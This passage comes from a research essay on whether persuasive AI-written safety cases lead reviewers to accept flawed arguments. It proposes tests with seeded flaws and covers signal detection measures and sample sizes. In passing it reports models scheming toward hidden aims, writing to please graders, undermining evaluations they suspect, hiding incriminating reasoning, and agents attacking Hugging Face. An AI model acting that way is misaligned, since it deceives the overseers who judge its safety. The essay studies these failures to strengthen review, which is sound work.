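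They also recommend that reviewers decide for themselves where a case is weakest before reading the developer's opinion. The experiments on confirmation bias suggest this is good advice.

### Language models as reviewers

Models could make review cheaper if they reviewed well. In a 2025 test by Yu and colleagues, four models produced 960 reviews of four published assurance cases, for systems including an infusion pump and a driving system. The models scored each case from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect) on four criteria, and every average score fell between 2.5 and 3.75. They agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict, although four cases provide only a weak test of agreement.

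Some of the cases contained real flaws. The infusion pump case includes an unsupported claim that the designers have dealt with the danger of a drug overdose. DeepSeek-R1 spotted this and recommended adding test results or a hazard analysis. But models asked to list duplicated labels sometimes missed some.

A missing argument is about the easiest flaw to find, and a persuasive author would write something in its place. A more informative test would replace the missing argument with a fluent but irrelevant paragraph and check whether the models still flagged the flaw. Yu and colleagues also had no answer key, so one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were. A reviewer could score well on all three and still accept most flawed cases.

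No published experiment appears to have given human safety case reviewers flawed cases written with varying persuasive skill and counted how many they accepted. Claims about whether professional reviewers would resist a persuasive model therefore rest on experiments with other kinds of assessors.

### When models also do the safety research

So far the evidence has been real, even where the text misused it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when models also produce the evidence. It examines a plan in which AI agents do most of the research into whether the next model is safe, and that model then does the same for its successor. At each stage, the research has to produce an overall estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. This estimate could take the form of a safety case.

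Their argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can safely measure how a powerful model would behave when it has a real chance to cause catastrophe, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how relevant the results are.
2. People are unreliable at such judgements, and at combining many results that may share the same errors. Agents trained on human feedback will be unreliable too.
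3. The agents' errors will be harder to catch than human ones. Training for approval concentrates errors where reviewers don't look, and there will be more research to read. Some mistakes will also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
4. Most sciences correct such errors by trying things and seeing what fails. Here the failure could be the deployment of a dangerous model.

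Shared errors can make a large body of evidence much weaker than it looks. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, then reads ten papers, all with favourable results. Each result would be certain if the model were safe and would have a one in three chance if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 240,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a wrong assumption that would make their results favourable whether or not the model was scheming, the chance of scheming falls only to about 1 in 41. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would hardly change it.

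Volume, shared assumptions and training for approval could let flawed arguments through review even if the models writing them are no better at safety research than a competent person. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about arguments that people cannot follow at all, which is a separate problem.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had already given a more optimistic view in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that researchers can now measure progress in many areas, for instance by having one model probe another for bad behaviour. He also argues that they only need to check the work of an automated researcher about as good as they are, in a field they know well, rather than the work of a superintelligence. He concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear criteria. A commenter replied that the judgements such tasks require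 can't be separated out and checked, because they are part of every step, including an agent's choice of what to graph.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that much safety research looks to him like normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating, while conceptual work is harder to check. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute is less optimistic about checking experimental work. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, he points out that the most direct way to test a safety method is often also the most dangerous.

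Chen and colleagues' results support Leike's view where good measurements exist. Their agents reduced all ten problems they tackled, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More importantly for a safety case, someone still has to argue that better benchmark scores make a model safe enough to deploy. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because success is defined by benchmarks, and they contrast such problems with the hard-to-supervise work that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

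### When experts rejected the models' research

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is the best evidence that knowledgeable reviewers can recognize weak AI-written research. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, and did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission, and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained, among other things, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

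This is encouraging, but these reviewers had unusual advantages. They had spent months on the same question, and they knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Few outside reviewers of a safety case will have already tried to answer its central question themselves. The experiment also used only two papers. Both were badly written, scoring 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, so it didn't test whether experts can resist a persuasive text.

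Less specialised reviewers are easier to get past. Kirgis and colleagues mention an automated system that submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. Ordinary peer review is also noisy enough to help authors who keep resubmitting. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

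The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts found later. A safety case reviewer would learn a lot from that record, but a developer could easily send only the final version.

### Review while training is under way

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before frontier training continues, which would move review to a much earlier stage. The month before, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had given two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The company's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and there was preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

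Earlier review fits Feakins and colleagues' call for safety evidence from the whole life of a system, but it also puts reviewers under more pressure. Expensive computers may stand idle while they read, so a three-month review like the one of DeepMind's case would be hard to accommodate. The model also changes during training, and each new stage needs an updated argument, which a language model can draft in minutes. Reviewers will be tempted to read only the new parts, and a weak premise that got through the first time could then stay in every later version.

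Developers could make this harder to exploit by recording, before a run begins, which test results would stop it. An author could still dispute what a bad result means, but could no longer decide afterwards that the test didn't matter.

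## How to measure whether reviewers can be talked into error

Nobody appears to have measured how often safety case reviewers accept flawed arguments, but researchers have already tried most of the methods such a test would need. Wen and colleagues compared approval with correctness, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the author, and Danry and colleagues showed people honest and deceptive explanations of similar length. A test of reviewers would combine these methods, using arguments like those in real safety cases and participants who assess such arguments professionally.

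### A test with known answers

1. Researchers collect arguments whose status they know. The example of the 200 failed tests would make a good item. In the sound version, the logs show that a skilled engineer solved most of the tasks in the same set-up. In the flawed version, the logs show the 30-step limit and the faulty tool, and nobody ran a positive control. Two specialists who didn't write the item confirm that the flaw defeats the conclusion and that the sound version has no comparable flaw.
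2. A model writes a plain version of each argument and a version meant to be as convincing as possible. Both use the same evidence. The convincing version may add claims and explanations, since much of the models' persuasive advantage seems to come from there, but it may not repair the flaw. Someone checks that the flaw is still present and still fatal.
3. Each reviewer reads a random selection of plain and convincing texts, and never sees the same argument twice. Nobody tells the reviewers that the study compares writing styles or how many of the arguments are flawed.
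4. Reviewers get the test logs, the tools they normally use, and hours instead of minutes.
5. For each argument, they record a verdict, their confidence, and the most serious defect they found. A reviewer who rejects a flawed argument because of a harmless inconsistency in its numbering has not found the flaw.
6. The researchers score the author and the reviewers separately on the underlying questions. The author model sees only the claim and the logs and says whether the evidence supports the claim. Another group of reviewers does the same without reading any argument.

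The last step is to distinguish persuasion from superior knowledge. Suppose the author and the unaided reviewers both answer about 70% of the underlying questions correctly, so the author has no advantage in the subject. If reviewers accept 20% of the flawed arguments in the plain version and 40% in the convincing one, the writing has misled them. Researchers who compare a model before and after training would have to score its problem-solving both times and look for a false acceptance rate that rises while the model's correctness does not.

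The unaided group's error rate is also a baseline for the other rates. If reviewers who see only the logs wrongly accept 30% of the unsupported claims, then the plain arguments reduced reviewers' errors and the convincing ones increased them.

The plain version has to be competently written. If it is confusing, reviewers may reject it for that reason, and the convincing version will look more dangerous than it is. Adding a version written by a human engineer would show whether the model misleads reviewers more than a good human author who makes the same mistake.

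### More lenient or worse at telling the difference

Reviewers can come to accept flawed arguments more often for two reasons, which call for different remedies. They may have lowered their standards for every argument, or they may have become worse at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, provides separate measures of the two.

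The theory assumes that each argument produces some level of conviction in the reviewer, that sound arguments produce more of it on average, and that the reviewer accepts anything above a threshold. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"). If conviction is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of argument,

$$d' = z(\text{acceptance rate for sound arguments}) - z(\text{false acceptance rate})$$

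where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who accepts 90% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones has a $d'$ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has a $d'$ of zero, however many arguments he or she accepts.

| Version read | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | $d'$ | Sound accepted if reviewers become strict enough to accept only 10% of flawed ones |
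|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 90% |
| Convincing, first possible result | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | 90% |
| Convincing, second possible result | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | 75% |

*All acceptance rates are invented.*

False acceptance is 25% in both possible results. If reviewers accept 97% of sound arguments and 25% of flawed ones, they can tell the two apart as well as before but have become more lenient. A stricter standard fully corrects this. A company could require higher confidence before approval, treat rejection as the default, or show reviewers how many flawed arguments they have accepted.

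If reviewers accept 90% of sound arguments and 25% of unsound ones, a stricter standard could bring false acceptance back to 10%, but they would then reject a quarter of the sound arguments. These reviewers need something that improves their judgment, such as more time, access to the raw logs, or a critic whose objections they can check.

The hypothetical reviewer from earlier, whose confidence rises by the same amount for every argument, shows pure leniency, with a $d'$ of 2 before and after persuasion. A similar pattern appears in Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims. Judges who talked to a single consultant became much readier to accept both true and false positions, but their ability to tell them apart hardly changed, with $d'$ rising only from 0.58 to 0.66. Debate raised $d'$ from about 0.67 to 1.05.

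Stricter standards alone would not have been enough for those judges, because strictness works well only for people who are already good at telling true positions from false ones. With a $d'$ of 0.66, a judge strict enough to accept 10% of false positions would accept only 27% of true ones.

The formula has some practical weaknesses. If reviewers accept every sound argument in a small test, $z$ is infinite, and researchers usually correct for this by adding half a judgment to each count. The assumption of equal spread may also be false, perhaps because flawed arguments vary more in how convincing they are. To help with this, researchers can use confidence ratings to calculate what the acceptance rates would have been at several thresholds, and check whether one version is worse at all of them.

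### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose a company wants to show that its reviewers accept fewer than 5% of flawed arguments. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that they accept none of $n$ independent seeded flaws would be $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. So if the reviewers accept none of 59 flaws, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If they accept one, the company needs a sample of 93 flaws to say the same. To show a rate below 1% with the same confidence, it needs 299 flaws with no acceptances.

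Good reviewers will often fail this test, because those who accept only 1% of flawed arguments have a 45% chance of accepting at least one of 59. A company that expects to publish a bound should plan to use more than the minimum of 59 flawed arguments, and should set the number in advance so that it can't keep adding more until the result looks good.

Comparing two versions of an argument takes a different calculation. The table gives the number of flawed arguments reviewers have to judge in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

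| False acceptance, plain and convincing | Judgments of flawed arguments per version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 10% and 25% | 100 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 14% and 20% | 615 |

For the invented reviewer, the last row matches the gap between an elite debater and a model. A test large enough to detect a doubling of false acceptance could easily miss that gap.

A test that uses confidence ratings needs fewer judgments than one that uses accept-or-reject verdicts. For that same reviewer, detecting the models' full shift of 12.9 points in average confidence takes about 38 judgments per version, while detecting the resulting change in acceptance, from 7% to 20%, takes over 100. But confidence can shift without anyone changing a verdict, so a test should record both.

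Measuring $d'$ also requires sound arguments. With 82 flawed and 82 sound arguments in each version, reviewers have to make 328 judgments. At half a day each, that is about 33 weeks of work for one person, which is feasible for a large developer. But 328 reviews as thorough as the one of DeepMind's safety case would take one person more than a century, so the test has to use single branches of a safety case. It will therefore miss one of the main ways a long document can mislead reviewers, which is by influencing where they look. A few full-length documents with several seeded flaws each could supplement the test.

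### Repeated judgments of the same argument

These numbers assume that the judgments are independent. They won't be if several reviewers read the same flawed argument, because some flaws are easy for everyone, or if one reviewer reads many arguments, because some reviewers are stricter than others. A common approximation divides the number of judgments by

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

where $m$ is the number of judgments in each group, for example all verdicts on one argument, and $r$ is the correlation between two judgments in the same group.

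Suppose ten reviewers each read the same six flawed arguments and accept none. Those 60 judgments would be enough for the 5% bound if they were independent. If $r$ is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 16 independent judgments, and the upper bound is roughly 17%. If reviewers always agree about a given flaw, they are equivalent to only six, and the bound is 39%. Correlation among one reviewer's judgments has the same effect. If a single reviewer catches 59 out of 59 flaws, the company has learned a lot about that reviewer but little about how others would perform.

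The effect of clustering on a comparison of two versions depends on the design. If each reviewer reads ten flawed arguments, all in the same version, and $r$ is 0.1, the number of judgments needed per version rises from 82 to 156. If each reviewer instead reads some arguments in each version, the reviewer's general strictness affects both versions and mostly cancels out. Differences in difficulty between arguments also mostly cancel out if every argument appears equally often in both versions. A balanced design can therefore need fewer judgments than the simple calculation suggests.

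The effect of convincing prose can differ from flaw to flaw, and these differences don't cancel out. Such prose might hide a missing control very well but barely hide an arithmetic mistake. A test with hundreds of judgments but only five flaws would provide little evidence about a sixth, so it is usually better to spend money on more flaws than on more reviewers per flaw.

### Where the flawed arguments come from

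Writing and checking the flawed arguments probably takes the most work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets in medicine (including surgery), mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with a small set on law. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with their errors. The paper also mentions earlier collections, but most contain easier questions or only mathematics. One of them, FELM, covers several fields and locates and explains each factual error.

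Models had two separate tasks, saying whether a solution was flawed and naming the flaw. The first task is scored with F1, which combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Detecting flaws (F1), best model and human experts | Naming the flaw, best model and human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 and 0.55 | 80% and 34% |
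| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 and 0.94 | 82% and 85% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 and 0.89 | 77% and 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for wrong reasons | not measured | 40% and 26% |

*The human figures come from one clinician for the exam questions and a majority vote of three for surgery.*

The last row matters most for safety review, where an argument can be flawed even though the system is safe. Assessors often spot a bad argument by noticing that its conclusion is wrong, and they do much worse when the conclusion is true. (The human experts also agreed poorly with one another about these arguments, so some of the difficulty may come from unreliable labels.) A test of reviewers should include flawed arguments with true conclusions, or it will make them look better than they are.

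GPT-4o detected flaws in a set of hard science questions about as well as stronger models did, but it was worse at naming them. This is a good reason to ask reviewers what the defect is, though grading their answers isn't simple. When Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct solution and the flawed one, its account of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time.

F1 scores are also hard to compare across datasets. An assessor who accepted everything would score about 0.44 on the medical exam questions, where most solutions are flawed, and 0.81 on the surgery sentences, where most are correct. The clinician's 0.55 on the exam questions was therefore not much better than accepting everything. Reporting the two acceptance rates separately, or $d'$, avoids this problem.

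The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. The annotated errors should still be useful for testing people, and for testing weaker models as judges.

### Putting the author between two levels of skill

Recchia and colleagues intended their data partly for sandwiching experiments, in which the author knows more than the assessor but less than an expert. Researchers score the result against the expert's judgment or an answer key to see whether an oversight method brings the assessor closer to the expert. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people questioned a model about difficult topics.

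The usual sandwiching experiment can make it hard to isolate the effect of persuasion. If the author knows much more about the subject than the assessor, a rise in false acceptances could come from either the author's knowledge or its writing. Researchers should choose an author that scores about as well as the assessors on the subject, and use the expert only to score the results. They could then repeat the test with an author that knows more but writes equally well, to measure how much the extra knowledge adds.

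### Do seeded flaws resemble natural ones?

The most serious objection to this kind of test is that inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An inserted error is often placed in an argument written to be correct, so it may clash with the surrounding text, whereas a model that unintentionally misinterprets its evidence will write the whole argument to fit that misinterpretation. Recchia and colleagues accept that their mix of errors may differ from what deceptive models or models trained in debate would produce.

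Natural errors can also be vaguer than any a researcher would think to insert. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's evaluators found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 in biology exercises. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on earlier work. A reviewer could not mark any single sentence in such a text as false, but a safety case with the same faults might deserve rejection.

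Software testers have long used a calculation that shows how much can depend on whether seeded errors are as easy to find as natural ones. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 seeded errors in a document, along with 8 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers have also caught 80% of the natural errors, so there were about 10 and 2 remain. If natural errors are only half as easy to find, the reviewers have caught 40% of them, so there were about 20 and 12 remain.

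The objection is much weaker against a comparison between plain and convincing versions of an argument. Both versions contain the same flaw, so its artificial origin can't explain a difference in how reviewers judge them. The origin could still matter if convincing prose hides natural flaws better or worse than seeded ones.

Researchers can check whether seeded flaws are a good enough substitute for natural errors. They can ask a model to write honest arguments about questions whose answers they know, keep the arguments that reach wrong answers, and use them alongside seeded flaws on the same subject. All the errors in the medical exam set arose this way. If convincing prose raises false acceptance by a similar amount for both kinds of flaw, the seeded ones are good enough. Natural errors are slower to collect and harder to sort by type, so it makes sense to use seeded flaws for most of the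 test.

Real reviewers may see few flawed arguments, but in a test where half are flawed, people soon become suspicious. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the reverse problem, how auditors can stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine, among its open questions. Using a realistic share of flaws makes the test much larger. If 5% of the arguments are flawed, reviewers have to read 1,640 in each version to judge 82 flawed ones.

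Slipping an occasional seeded flaw into reviewers' ordinary work would reduce the cost. Airports do this by showing security staff images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens. Reviewers would have to agree to the practice in general, and someone would have to remove each seeded flaw before the company made any decision.

### What developers measure now

Developers test whether their models can manipulate people, but mainly because someone might misuse the models against the public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the most explicit threshold, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, to an extent that could reasonably cause severe harm. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

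For models that reach the threshold, the framework calls for a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The sections on risk acceptance and governance include no test of how many flawed safety cases that function would accept. The requirement to reduce risks from misuse applies to external deployment but not to use inside the company, where a model would write safety arguments. A model could therefore reach the manipulation threshold and still draft documents for the people who decide on its release.

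Google DeepMind (2026) describes a manipulation experiment that would be easy to adapt. It records participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to different conditions, and measures their attitudes and behaviour afterwards. In one condition the model is explicitly told to steer participants, in another it is given no such instruction, and a third uses no AI. The researchers measure both how often the model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. Replacing the participants with reviewers and the topics with arguments of known status would give most of the test described above.

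OpenAI, by contrast, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it would handle persuasion outside its main framework for severe risks, through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Judging by the summary of the company's documentation in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the assessment of severe risks for its latest models still covers biology, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

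Some of OpenAI's other tests are closer to the problem. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests of whether models deceive users, such as when a search tool is broken. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model considers in its written reasoning how someone will grade or monitor it, and how often it acts on this in a way that undermines the evaluation. A model that learns to write for its grader is an obvious candidate for judge hacking. But these tests measure the model's conduct, so they would miss an honest model whose mistakes are convincing. The same system card also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning.

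Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. With reduced safety training, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. In July 2026, Anthropic had judged that a similar version of Opus 5 was far from able to run such an operation by itself. A campaign also requires managing accounts and choosing audiences, so a low score is weak evidence that a model can't write a misleading technical argument.

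Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would be good material for testing reviewers because it divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, and the value of that review depends on how many errors Claude would catch. Anthropic could measure this by giving Claude copies of the report that each contain one weakened claim. A model from another developer should review the copies too, since Claude may share blind spots with related models.

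No developer appears to have published a false acceptance rate for its own safety reviewers. Some may have measured it privately, but outsiders who rely on the reviews can't use unpublished results.

### Warning signs when nobody knows the answer

A test with known answers estimates how reviewers perform in general, but it can't show whether they are right about the safety case they are reviewing. There are some indirect signs of this, and developers need them all the more because inspecting the author's internal activity may not help, as Wen's failed probe showed.

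Disagreement between reviewers who work independently is the easiest sign of error to collect. If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on the same argument, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Reviewers who disagree on 20% of arguments are wrong at least 10% of the time on average.

In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on such documents, thought the estimate made that decision untenable. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so it doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's decision, but a third reviewer should look first at gaps like this.

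Agreement between reviewers is less informative, because persuasion can produce it. Suppose two reviewers each accept a flawed argument with probability 40%, independently. They will disagree 48% of the time. If more persuasive writing raises the probability to 90%, they will disagree only 18% of the time, even though each is now much more likely to be wrong. So if disagreement falls after a developer starts using a model to write its safety cases, that alone is not evidence that the safety cases have improved.

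A more direct check is to have someone other than the author reduce the safety case to a list of claims, the evidence for each, and the inferences that connect them. Some reviewers, chosen at random, see only this list, and the others see the full text. If reviewers accept the list much less often, the prose was part of what persuaded those who read the full text.

Reviewers may accept an argument less often when its explanations are removed. That drop could be legitimate, since a good explanation helps people understand why evidence matters. Researchers can measure a normal drop by removing the explanations from arguments already known to be sound or flawed. If this typically lowers acceptance by 5 points for sound arguments and 25 for flawed ones, a drop of 20 points is concerning. A real safety case will rarely have enough reviewers to measure such a drop precisely, so it is better to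 compare their confidence ratings for each claim with and without the explanations. The most useful result may be a list of the claims that look weaker without them.

Another bad sign is confidence that doesn't match accuracy. In the debate experiments, one in four of the most confident judges was wrong. Evaluators can't score a reviewer's confidence in a safety case whose truth is unknown, but they can score predictions about things that someone will soon find out, such as whether a skilled engineer will solve most of the test tasks, or whether a rerun with a larger step limit will change the result. If reviewers who read the full text make more confident but no more accurate predictions than those who read the stripped list, the text has made them more confident without improving their understanding.

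These predictions also help combine verdicts. UK AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident raters improves the training of models. For safety review, this probably depends on whether confident reviewers are right more often, because otherwise the weighting favours whoever found the text most convincing.

The length of reviewers' notes may be an easier signal to collect. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the judge's assessments became much shorter as the solver learned to exploit the judge. People write less for many reasons, including tiredness and familiarity with the subject. But if reviewers approve longer safety cases with shorter notes, a manager should ask which parts they checked.
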